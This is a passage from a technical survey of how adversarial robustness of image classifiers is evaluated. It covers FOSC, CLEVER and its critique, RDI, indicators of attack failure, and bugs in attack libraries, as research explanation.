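| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

At a perturbation limit of 255/255, the attack is effectively unlimited and should reduce accuracy to 0%, but the attack using cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 100% for one network and 64.4% for the other.

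A random start does not reliably solve the problem because, as Mahmood and colleagues point out, the gradient can also be zero at the next point. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* offers a more direct fix, which is to divide the logits by the gap between the two largest before computing cross-entropy and treat that gap as a constant when differentiating. For the ballot image above, this shrinks the gap from 97.8 to 1 and gives the wrong class a probability of 27%. Whichever loss evaluators use, they should log ‖g‖₁ next to FOSC and count the images where ‖g‖₁ is exactly zero.

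### Zero at the wrong maximum

FOSC uses the gradient at a single point, so it can't show whether a local maximum is the highest loss in the region. In the one-variable example, FOSC is zero where PGD gets stuck at δ ≈ 0.71, although the loss at δ = −1 is higher by 0.72. If five random starts all ended at 0.71, FOSC would be zero for each of them.

Real attacks also settle below the highest loss they could reach. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss tended to level off at every step size, and APGD always reached a higher loss. The loss can level off because the attack is on a local peak or because its steps keep jumping over a higher point. FOSC, which Croce and Hein did not report, could help distinguish these cases. New starting points or a different loss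 may help if FOSC is near zero and the gradient hasn't vanished, while shorter steps may help if FOSC is high.

An attack can also find the true maximum of a loss that does not match the model's decisions. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) study defences that add a dummy class for every real one. These defences train the model to assign adversarial examples to the dummy class of their correct label, then convert dummy predictions back into the corresponding real class.

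Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5, its dummy 4 and the best other real class 3. An attack whose only objective is to push the correct class out of first place can succeed by raising the dummy to 6, but the final prediction is still correct. The prediction changes only if another real class beats both the correct class and its dummy.

Yu and colleagues built an attack that pushes down both logits and gradually shifts the weight between them. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it lowered the robust accuracy of a leading defence of this type from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%. On another version of the defence, PGD on cross-entropy left 60.64% accuracy and a margin attack left 71.72%, so the margin loss was less effective even though it normally follows a model's decisions most closely. Yu and colleagues do not use FOSC, but FOSC is always relative to the loss an attacker chose, so a value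 of zero for the unsuitable loss would not show whether the attack had converged on the suitable one.

### High values with little to gain

Multiplying a loss by ten also multiplies FOSC by ten, but PGD takes exactly the same steps because the signs of the gradient don't change. FOSC values and thresholds therefore can't be compared across models or losses. The threshold of 0.5 that Wang and colleagues started from is specific to their networks and loss.

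Rescaling the logits has a less predictable effect on FOSC. The two-class model used earlier has a margin of 1 − 0.2t after t brightness steps, and its copy makes the same decisions with logits 100 times as large. With ε equal to eight brightness steps, if an attack stops at t = 4, where both models are still correct, FOSC on cross-entropy is 0.36 for the original and about 0.0000002 for the copy. If it stops at t = 6, where both misclassify, FOSC is 0.22 for the original and 40 for the copy.

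Dividing by the largest possible linear gain from the original image removes the units:

r = c(x_k) / (ε‖g‖₁)

This ratio runs from 0, when every pixel with a nonzero gradient is at the correct edge, to 2, when all of them are at the wrong edge. It equals 1 if the attack has not moved. For both versions of the two-class model, it is 0.5 at t = 4 and 0.25 at t = 6. The ratio is undefined when the gradient is zero, so an evaluator has to count those images separately. The ratio is derived from the formula rather than from an experiment, so any cut-off has to come from a reference model.

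A fixed step size can also produce a high FOSC. In the one-variable example, PGD from δ = 0 with steps of 0.1 climbs to 0.7, steps over the peak to 0.8, and then alternates between the two. An attack with 11 steps ends at 0.7, where FOSC is 0.005. An attack with ten steps ends at 0.8, where the slope is negative, so the linear approximation is highest at δ = −1 and FOSC is 0.27. The loss differs by only 0.006 between the two points. There happens to be an adversarial example in the direction of −1, but FOSC would be the same if the loss on the left were flat. It therefore makes sense to halve the step size a few times at the end of the attack, as APGD does when progress stalls, before interpreting a high FOSC.

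The closed form also ignores the limits on pixel values. A black pixel has a value of 0 and can't get any darker. If its gradient is −0.5 and ε = 0.03, it adds 0.015 to FOSC, although no valid image could realise this gain. Croce and Hein include the range from 0 to 1 in the threat model, whereas the region that Wang and colleagues use depends only on ε. With vᵢ for a pixel's value at the end point, the corrected version is

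c = Σ max{gᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ), gᵢ(lᵢ − vᵢ)}, where uᵢ = min(xᵢ + ε, 1) and lᵢ = max(xᵢ − ε, 0)

Given both limits and the gradient, the largest gain for the black pixel is zero. The correction takes one extra line of code and matters most for images with large black or white areas, such as MNIST digits and scanned ballots.

### TRADES runs that differ only in their seed

Despite these weaknesses, FOSC can be useful for following one model through training, where the architecture, the loss and ε stay the same. Li and colleagues used it in this way in 2024 to study TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises

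L(x, y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, to penalise differences between the class probabilities p for the clean image and for the worst perturbed version the attack finds. A larger β gives more weight to robustness.

Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in their random seed. Most runs went normally, but some ended like the second one in the table.

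| Run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 points |

Someone who compared these two networks by PGD-10 accuracy would choose the unstable one, which is about half as accurate as the other under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable when the model's accuracy under PGD was eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. This is a version of the warning sign that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. The criterion can miss smaller overestimates of robustness and cases where Square Attack also fails.

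Instability was more likely with smaller batches, a lower β and a larger learning rate, and more likely on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. At β = 6, a common choice for TRADES, no setting had more than one unstable run in ten. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, though. Even if none of the ten is unstable, the true rate of instability could plausibly be as high as 26%.

Even if only one run in ten were unstable, this would still be a problem when selecting models by PGD accuracy. With five seeds, the chance of at least one unstable run would be 41%, and that run could be selected because of its inflated score. The same problem can occur within a single run if the training script keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy.

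When a run became unstable, FOSC and SGCS (the average agreement between gradient signs across the steps of an attack) changed abruptly together. This is more convincing than a jump in FOSC alone, because longer gradients would raise FOSC but leave SGCS, which uses only their signs, unchanged. A change in both suggests that PGD was stopping with first-order gains left and that its gradients no longer agreed with one another. Li and colleagues diagnosed gradient masking from these measures and from plots of the loss.

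Some unstable runs later recovered from masking without intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. This observation led them to monitor FOSC during training and add Gaussian noise to the input images when it exceeds a threshold. The noise is meant to disturb the network enough to bring it back to a regular state. They recommend this alongside more conventional options, such as choosing safer settings or retraining with a new seed.

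The remedy makes the training procedure react to FOSC, so the procedure might lower FOSC without making the attack more effective. A low FOSC is then weaker evidence of an effective attack, so the noise should count as successful only if the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy closes and accuracy under AutoAttack does not fall.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other models, since Li and colleagues used only one architecture, ResNet-18. They give no value for the FOSC threshold, and a value from their networks would be of limited use elsewhere because FOSC depends on the scale of the loss.

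TRADES is not always the less stable method. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared it with PGD training on images with completely random labels. PGD training could fail to converge, which the paper links to unstable gradients, while TRADES fit the labels. That experiment tested whether training converges, whereas Li and colleagues tested whether an attack on the trained network converges. Both results can be true because a method that trains smoothly can still produce a network on which the PGD attack fails.

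### Logging FOSC during training

The TRADES results support recording FOSC whenever validation measures PGD accuracy and rejecting checkpoints where FOSC jumps. This takes little extra computation, since PGD-10 already computes ten gradients per image and FOSC needs only one more, at the end point.

1. Attack the same validation images at every check, with the same random starts, step size and number of steps.
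2. Log the mean and median FOSC, the mean of ‖g‖₁, and the share of images with a gradient of exactly zero. SGCS takes no extra gradients, so log it as well.
3. Set aside checkpoints where FOSC is far above its values at recent checks. Be especially suspicious if PGD accuracy rises at the same time.
4. Set aside checkpoints where FOSC and ‖g‖₁ suddenly fall towards zero together, since the gradients may have vanished.
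5. Choose the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy from those that remain, and run AutoAttack on it.

The fourth step goes beyond what Li and colleagues tested, but without it the rule would accept networks like the ballot classifiers.

Deciding how large a jump in FOSC should count takes judgement. FOSC drifts during normal training, as Wang and colleagues found between epochs 10 and 60, and it may also shift when the learning rate changes. Logging FOSC in a few runs that AutoAttack has confirmed as regular shows how much variation to expect. The threshold can be strict, because training produces many checkpoints and rejecting a sound one does little harm. If a doubtful checkpoint is also the best one by PGD accuracy, running Square Attack on a few hundred images is usually enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in the unstable run.

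Unstable runs can recover, so rejecting one checkpoint doesn't require discarding the run. But a later checkpoint with a normal FOSC still has to pass AutoAttack.

A finished model has no earlier FOSC value to compare with, so FOSC is more useful for deciding which images to attack again. An evaluator can sort the images that survived PGD by the ratio r and rerun the attack with more, smaller steps on those with the highest r. If many of them are now misclassified, the first attack had not converged and overestimated robust accuracy. Surviving images with r near zero need a different starting point or loss, because more steps from the same end point are unlikely to change the result.

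## Scores that estimate robustness without running an attack

Evaluators apply FOSC and the gradient cosines to an attack they have already chosen, so these measures miss the same weaknesses in the model that the attack misses. Evaluators would like a score that doesn't depend on the choice of attack and preferably takes less computation than running a full set of attacks.

A score that doesn't search for adversarial examples has to assume something about the model, such as that gradients at random points show how steep the model gets anywhere nearby, or that classes far apart in the model's output are hard to confuse. Gradient length and linearisation error also need little or no attacking, but they don't estimate r*, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on r*, and a guarantee of security needs a lower bound.

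### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced CLEVER to estimate such a lower bound. Let m(x) be the predicted class's logit minus the logit of some other class. The prediction can't switch to that class until m falls to zero. If m never changes by more than L per unit of distance, a change of size r leaves a margin of at least m(x) − L·r, so

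r* ≥ m(x) / L

L, called a local Lipschitz constant, is the maximum length of the gradient of m in the region. For example, if the margin is 6 and L = 2, no change smaller than 3 can succeed. The gradient's length is Euclidean when changes are measured by Euclidean distance, and is the sum of the absolute values of its entries when they are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

Nobody can compute the gradient at every point, so CLEVER estimates L from samples:

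1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around the image, compute the gradient of m at each, and keep the greatest length.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme value theory describes how the largest of many samples behaves, and this distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Divide m(x) by the estimate and cap the result at R. To cover every possible misclassification, repeat for each other class and take the lowest score.

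This takes 512,000 gradients per image and class. On a graphics card of the time, each batch of 1,024 gradients took five seconds for a ResNet-50, so the full computation took about 42 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

In the one-variable example at the start, sampling slopes works better than PGD. The loss must rise by 0.593 to cause a misclassification, and its slope is steepest at δ = −1, where its magnitude is 2.6, so the nearest adversarial example must be at least 0.23 away. It is actually about 0.87 away, so the bound is correct but loose. About 95% of the time, even ten random samples would include a slope steep enough to keep the estimate below 0.87.

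An image has too many dimensions for samples to cover the ball this well. Weng and colleagues set the radius R to 5. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so 99% of uniform samples lie more than 4.99 from the image. An attack on their undefended convolutional CIFAR-10 network found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.195, about 1/25 as far away. If the model is steep only close to the image, as Gomes found in masked networks, the samples can miss the steep part, and the score will then be too high.

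The table compares CLEVER with the average Euclidean distance at which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded. The target in each case is the class with the second-highest probability.

| Network | Attack succeeds at | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, defensive distillation | 0.296 | 0.220 |
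| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, convolutional, defensive distillation | 1.542 | 1.330 |
| MNIST, convolutional, bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 |

The attack succeeded on every image, so the average of a true lower bound could not exceed the attack's average distance. The average CLEVER score does exceed it in the first and last rows, so CLEVER was too high for at least some images. In the first row, which is for a network with no defence, the average score is more than twice the attack's average distance. For every image on that network, the maxima had passed a statistical test of fit to a reverse Weibull distribution, so a good fit does not show that the score is a true lower bound.

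Bounded ReLU limits how large a unit's activation can get. On MNIST, the attack needed slightly smaller changes with this defence than without it, but the CLEVER score rose by 60%. One possible reason is that a unit at its limit has a gradient of zero, and many units may reach their limits at points far from the image.

Weng and colleagues emphasised that CLEVER was below the attack's distance in most cases. It exceeded that distance for at most 4% of ImageNet images on a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet. On an Inception-v3, it did so for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. They also interpreted the defended networks' higher scores as real gains in robustness.

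### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to give a vulnerable model a perfect score. Take an undefended network f and round its input first:

F(x) = f(h(x)), where h(x) = ⌈c·x⌉ / c

With c = 255 and pixel values from 0 to 1, h changes each value by less than one brightness step, so F is about as easy to fool as f. But h is flat everywhere except at its jumps. A random point almost never lands on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero, the estimate of L is zero, and CLEVER returns its maximum score, R.

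CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. A staircase doesn't have one, so Goodfellow made the constant finite by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. The ramps have to be very narrow. If they take up a fifth of each step, as in his illustration, about 600 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values land on a ramp and have five times their usual gradient, which lowers the score. With ramps that take up only 10⁻¹² of each step, the chance that any of the 512,000 samples has a nonzero gradient is about 0.2%.

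Rounding in computer arithmetic, which made the ballot classifiers' gradients vanish, can unintentionally have the same effect as such a staircase. Goodfellow points out that this can happen with saturated sigmoid units. CLEVER's output doesn't show when this happens, so a user with a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it, and that its random samples are likely to escape a small region of masked gradients around the image. For staircases they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had used to attack thermometer encoding. Here it means ignoring h when computing the gradient. They argued that this is legitimate because CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know what their model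 does to its input.

They tried it on an ImageNet network with two transformations that block gradients, JPEG compression and a reduction from eight bits per colour to three. With BPDA, the average scores were 19% to 28% lower than for the network alone, so hiding the gradient did not raise the score for either transformation.

The reply addresses only a staircase that the evaluator already knows about. Someone has to notice the masking before applying BPDA, and at that point they could also use BPDA in an attack. The version with ramps is harder to notice because it is differentiable, so software will compute its gradient without an error. Using BPDA also means the theory behind the score no longer applies, because the gradients are not those of the function being tested. The same paper introduces a second-order CLEVER that samples curvature, but a staircase's curvature, like its gradient,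 is zero almost everywhere.

### Estimated and certified bounds

One of Goodfellow's criticisms is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A certified bound requires a value of L that provably holds at every point of the region. One way to get such a value is to multiply the maximum factors by which the layers can stretch a change. If three layers each stretch a change by at most 10 times, L is at most 1,000. Its true value might be only 50. A margin of 6 would then give a certified distance of 0.006, when 0.12 would have been correct. The certificate is too cautious, but it is still safe to rely on.

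Sampling tends to err in the other direction. The largest sampled gradient can't exceed the true maximum, so dividing by it gives a distance that is too large or exactly right. The Weibull fit is meant to correct this by extrapolating, but it uses only the sampled gradients, so it can't help if they are all zero.

A CLEVER score of 0.1 and a certified distance of 0.1 therefore support different claims, and a report should list them in separate columns. Certificates can also be wrong if the verifier has bugs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

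### A score tested on masked models

In 2019, *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* proposed a score based on how far a model's output can move within the threat model:

ψ(x) = 1 / max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(P(x) ‖ P(x + δ))

P is a version of the model's class probabilities, and KL is the divergence that TRADES also uses. A stable model has a small maximum divergence and a high ψ. The paper presents ψ as a property of the model, but it finds the maximum by gradient ascent, as PGD does with a different loss. If the ascent misses the maximum, ψ comes out too high. The ascent needs a random start because at δ = 0 the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

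ψ is useful because of how it normalises the logits. It divides them by the largest absolute logit, adds 1 to each, and divides the results by their sum, instead of applying softmax. Logits of (10, 4, −2) become (2, 1.4, 0.8) and then (0.48, 0.33, 0.19). Multiplying the logits by 100 gives the same result, so high confidence doesn't flatten the loss. If an attack changes the logits to (6, 7, −2), the model predicts the second class, the divergence is 0.023 and ψ is 44.

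The paper tested ψ on two defences that make gradients vanish. Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's softened probabilities, and gradient inhibition is a second defence with the same effect on the gradient. The CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 were:

| Training | PGD-30 | Margin attack, 30 steps | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.1% | 0.0% | 58.3 |
| Defensive distillation | 72.3% | 0.0% | 60.5 |
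| Gradient inhibition | 79.7% | 0.1% | 70.0 |
| PGD training | 39.6% | 38.7% | 182.6 |

Under PGD on cross-entropy, the two masked networks appear more robust than the PGD-trained one, but ψ correctly places them close to the undefended network. The result was the same on MNIST. This is direct evidence that ψ can detect overestimated robustness, but only when the masking comes from saturated outputs, which the normalisation was designed to remove. The margin attack also detects this masking, and it produces adversarial examples as well. On Goodfellow's staircase, gradient ascent would find no divergence and ψ would be infinite.

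ψ is also hard to compare between models. With 1,000 classes the normalised probabilities are all small and similar, so an undefended ImageNet network scores about 170,000. Even on CIFAR-10, an undefended ResNet-18 has a ψ of 67.9 in one of the paper's comparisons and 110.9 in another. The second value is higher than the 86.5 of a small convolutional network that kept 14.8% accuracy under the margin attack.

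### Why agreement with attacks is not enough

Most other scores have been validated by their correlation with attack results on ordinary models. The data for ψ show that this test is too weak. The paper also reports results for three CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture and no masking defence: one undefended, one trained with a gradient penalty and one trained on PGD examples. Across these three, ψ has a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy under PGD and 0.99 with accuracy under the margin attack, which is too close to tell which of the two ψ follows. Across the four networks in the table, ψ has a correlation of −0.09 with accuracy under PGD and above 0.99 with accuracy under the margin attack.

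Three or four networks are far too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact values. On an ordinary model, measured robust accuracy is close to the true figure, so a score that tracks one also tracks the other. A validation set with no models whose robust accuracy is overestimated therefore can't show whether the score detects overestimation. Adding masked models to the set should make a good score agree less with the results of the attack they defeat.

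### RDI

The Robustness Difference Index, RDI, has this gap in its validation. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, compute it from clean images alone:

1. Run the test images through the model and record a feature vector for each, with one entry per class.
2. Group the vectors by predicted class and find the centre of each group.
3. Average the distance from the vectors to their own group's centre (IntraD).
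4. Average the distance from the group centres to the mean of all the centres (InterD).

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

RDI lies between −1 and 1. If the centres are 10 from their mean and the vectors are 4 from their centres, RDI is 0.6. Multiplying all features by a constant doesn't change it. RDI took an average of 4.43 seconds across six architectures and five datasets, while a PGD evaluation took 133.39 seconds, hence the claimed thirtyfold speed-up.

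On each dataset, Song and colleagues ranked six or seven architectures by average accuracy under four attacks, and ranking them by RDI gave the same order. Almost all PGD-trained networks also had a higher RDI than their undefended versions. None of these tests used a defence known to mask gradients, and some of the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, for example, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025 with ε = 0.1, so its steps could move a pixel by at most a quarter of ε.

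Unlike CLEVER, RDI also doesn't measure how quickly the features change when the pixels do. Suppose two models place an image 10 units from the nearest class boundary in feature space. If one brightness step moves the first model's features by at most 1 unit, an attacker needs at least ten steps. If one step can move the second model's features by 20 units, half a step may be enough. Both models can have the same RDI, because the clean images it uses contain no information about this difference.

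One advantage of ignoring gradients is that RDI can help expose defences that merely hide them. Goodfellow's staircase, for example, would stop PGD completely but can't alter RDI, because it leaves ordinary 8-bit images unchanged. A defence that raises PGD accuracy but not RDI is therefore suspect. Label smoothing could defeat this comparison. It can make attacks fail too easily, and it should also raise RDI, because it trains all images of a class towards the same output pattern, which should pull their features together. Models trained with label smoothing would be a fair test of RDI.

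Talluri uses RDI for screening before slower attacks and reports a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. At 0.81, about one pair of models in ten is in the wrong order. Talluri also reports that 92% of the configurations flagged for gradient masking really had it. The screening combines RDI with FOSC, so this figure can't be credited to RDI, and it doesn't measure how many masked configurations went unflagged. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its results need replication.

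### Geometry of representations and boundaries

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how far an attack moves an image's activations inside a network. They trained 48 small MNIST networks, 45 of them on examples from one of three single-step attacks. They mapped the last hidden layer's activations to three dimensions and divided the average movement under attack by the typical distance between clean images.

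When each network was tested on the attack it was trained on, the networks trained on what the paper calls the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy. But under the three larger attack limits, their representations moved further than those of any other defended group. The weakness of the ℓ∞ attack explains much of this conflict. It divides the gradient by the gradient's largest entry and multiplies by ε, so only the most sensitive pixel moves by the full ε, whereas FGSM moves every pixel that far. The undefended networks lost only 5.5 points of accuracy under this attack, compared with 23.2 under FGSM.

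So the networks trained on the weaker attack had looked robust because their test was easy, and the geometric measure ranked them lower. But accuracy gives the same ranking when every network is tested with FGSM. At the largest ε, the networks trained on the weaker attack lost 72.1 points of accuracy and the FGSM-trained ones lost 32.6. The geometric measure also needs adversarial examples, so it depends on the attack. It ranked the FGSM-trained networks highest, but catastrophic overfitting can affect networks trained this way, and Ismalej and colleagues ran no multi-step attack that could have revealed it.

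Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured where a CIFAR-10 network's decision boundary lies. For each of 100 images, they searched for the smallest change that caused a misclassification, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They found that the boundary is close to the images in many directions, and adversarial training moves it further away and makes it flatter.

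The search minimises a combination of distance and inverse cross-entropy, so it is effectively an attack. Paiton and colleagues describe the distances as empirical upper bounds. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks, none of which had a known masking defence. On a masked network, the search could stop too far from the input and overestimate the distance to the boundary.

The second half of their method is less vulnerable to gradient masking because it uses only the predicted class. They drew 100 random directions within the space spanned by the misclassifications they had found, and located the boundary along each by repeatedly halving an interval. An evaluator who has a few adversarial examples from another model or attack could search the space they span in the same way, even if the model's gradients are masked.

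## Testing the attack instead of the model

Most of the scores in the previous section either become unreliable when a model masks its gradients or rely on a search that can fail in the same way as an attack. An evaluator can also test whether the attack could have found an adversarial example if one existed. If it could not, the robust accuracy it produced is not evidence that the model is robust, though it may be. Evaluators can watch an attack for signs of malfunction, or they can plant an adversarial example near each image and count how many the attack finds.

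### Six indicators of attack failure

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) define six indicators, each for a different fault in a gradient attack. For each image, an indicator equals 1 if its fault is present and 0 otherwise.

| Indicator | Equals 1 if | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA, which ignores the faulty component when computing the gradient |
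| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average over 100 points within 0.001 of the image | EoT, or averaging over nearby inputs |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a point that the model classifies correctly | Return the best point, not the last |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
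| Transfer failure | The result fools the simplified model the attack used, but not the full defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

For unstable predictions, let L₀ be the loss at the image and L₁, …, L₁₀₀ the losses at the nearby points. The indicator uses the average relative change, with a ceiling of 1:

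V = min{(1/100) · Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|, 1}

Across nine models, V averaged 0.41 for k-Winners Take All, 1 for a defence that randomly transforms its input, and less than 0.04 for each of the others. Pintor and colleagues note that any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have given the same result.

Their paper is inconsistent about where the 100 points lie. The text describes a ball with a Euclidean radius of 0.001, which moves a typical pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by less than 0.005 brightness steps. The pseudocode lets every pixel value vary independently by up to 0.0005, or 0.13 brightness steps. Both versions detect only very fine roughness and can miss the small ripple that stopped PGD in the section on plots. That ripple repeats once per brightness step. If the loss at the image is 0.3, moving 0.13 brightness steps along it changes the loss by less than 7%, so the indicator stays at 0.

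Silent success is a fault in the attack's code that makes it discard an adversarial example it has found. An attack might reach an adversarial example at step 12 but end at step 20 on a correctly classified point. If the code returns only the last point, the evaluator counts the image as robust. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD implementations of the four most widely used Python attack libraries: Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. AutoAttack has a related problem. It returns the original image when it fails, so someone who then tries those results on a second model is testing unaltered images. A wrapper that records every point the attack visits fixes both problems without changes to the library.

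### Computing incomplete optimisation

Pintor and colleagues write attacks as minimisation problems. For a loss that the attack tries to raise, let Mₜ be the highest loss it has reached by step t. After n steps, the share of the improvement that came from the last ten is

D = (Mₙ − Mₙ₋₁₀) / (Mₙ − M₀)

Here are some invented values for one image:

| Step | Loss at this step | Highest loss so far | D if the attack stops here |
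|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | – |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 100% |
| 20 | 1.150 | 1.150 | 26% |
| 30 | 1.080 | 1.190 | 4% |
| 40 | 1.198 | 1.198 | 0.8% |

At step 30, for example, D = (1.190 − 1.150)/(1.190 − 0.200) = 0.040/0.990, or about 4%. Using the highest loss so far keeps the dip at that step from affecting the result. Only the 40-step attack has a D below the 1% threshold. An attack with exactly ten steps always has a D of 100% if it makes any progress, so D can't confirm that PGD-10 has converged. Unlike FOSC, another measure of convergence, D needs only losses that the attack can record as it runs, and it doesn't change when the loss is multiplied by a constant.

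An attack can also converge in the wrong place. In the one-variable example from the start, where PGD gets stuck at δ ≈ 0.71, D is zero after 20 steps of 0.1 and the first five indicators equal 0. PGD would also get stuck there without a limit on δ, so the sixth indicator equals 1.

Before the attack, Pintor and colleagues compute the first two indicators on ten random images, because either fault would make a full run useless. After the run, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, apply the remedies, and repeat the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails without an apparent fault, they run the unconstrained attack, again on ten images. If a fault affects one image in ten, a random sample of ten will still miss it 35% of the time.

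### Seven defences before and after the fixes

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, using 100 test images for each, and then fixed the faults that the indicators revealed. They also ran both versions of APGD, the adaptive PGD in AutoAttack, as untargeted attacks. The last four columns give robust accuracy.

| Defence | Faults in the original attack | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | After fixes |
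|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
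| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimisation, transfer failure, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Some of the fixes were simple. Ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to differ from one another, was originally tested with only ten PGD steps, and 100 steps reduced its accuracy to zero. Turning a Weakness into a Strength detects adversarial examples by how much the model's decision changes around an input. The paper tested this detector using PGD without the sign operation, so each step was proportional to the gradient. If a gradient entry is 0.001 and the step size is 0.01, 50 steps move a pixel value by about an eighth of a brightness level, when the limit is eight levels.

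Other fixes took more computation or knowledge of the defence. For k-Winners Take All, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the image. Some images still showed incomplete optimisation, so 9% may be too high. Deep neural rejection adds a class for suspicious inputs. The original attack sometimes got stuck in that class, so the new attack used a loss that avoids it. For another defence, Pintor and colleagues combined JPEG compression with a layer that produces misleading gradients. The original attack had used a copy of the network without the compression. The new attack applied BPDA to both components and used PGD to make the wrong prediction as confident as possible.

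Neither version of APGD matched the fixed attacks in every case. APGD-CE failed against defensive distillation because the saturated outputs made its gradients vanish. APGD-DLR did poorly against deep neural rejection because that model often gives nearly equal scores to all classes, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. AutoAttack now warns about randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a model if its accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that the RobustBench flag can miss a flawed evaluation, since black-box attacks find adversarial examples less easily and need more computation.

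These results show that the indicators can diagnose faulty attacks, but are weaker evidence of how well they would detect unfamiliar faults. Earlier researchers had shown that six of the seven evaluations were wrong, and Pintor and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same models. The only sound evaluations in this comparison were of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator equalled 1 for either.

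Results on six other published defences are harder to interpret. For each defence, the unconstrained attack failed on between two and ten of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. They did not report a stronger attack on any of these defences, so we don't know how much the evaluations overestimated robustness, if at all. One of the six defences trains with extra unlabelled data, and Gomes found only a two-point difference between its PGD and AutoAttack accuracy.

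Pintor and colleagues also state that a stronger attack may still lower robust accuracy even when no indicator reveals a fault. They compare this with software testing, which can fix known bugs but can't prove none remain. The earlier example with two wrong classes, A and B, shows how this can happen. The attack converges just short of class A and would reach it if there were no limit on the change. All six indicators can therefore equal 0 while an adversarial example for class B exists within ε.

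### One attack in several libraries

Two evaluators can run an attack with the same name and get different results because they use different libraries. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Researchers also compare attacks that were tested on different models, with different measures of success and unequal amounts of computation. The warning draws on an earlier benchmark, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which tested 102 implementations of gradient attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

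The benchmark's score, optimality, compares accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes instead of at one ε. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on clean images and ε₀ the size at which the best results of all attacks combined reduce accuracy to zero. If A is the area under the accuracy curve for one attack and A* the area for the combined results, then

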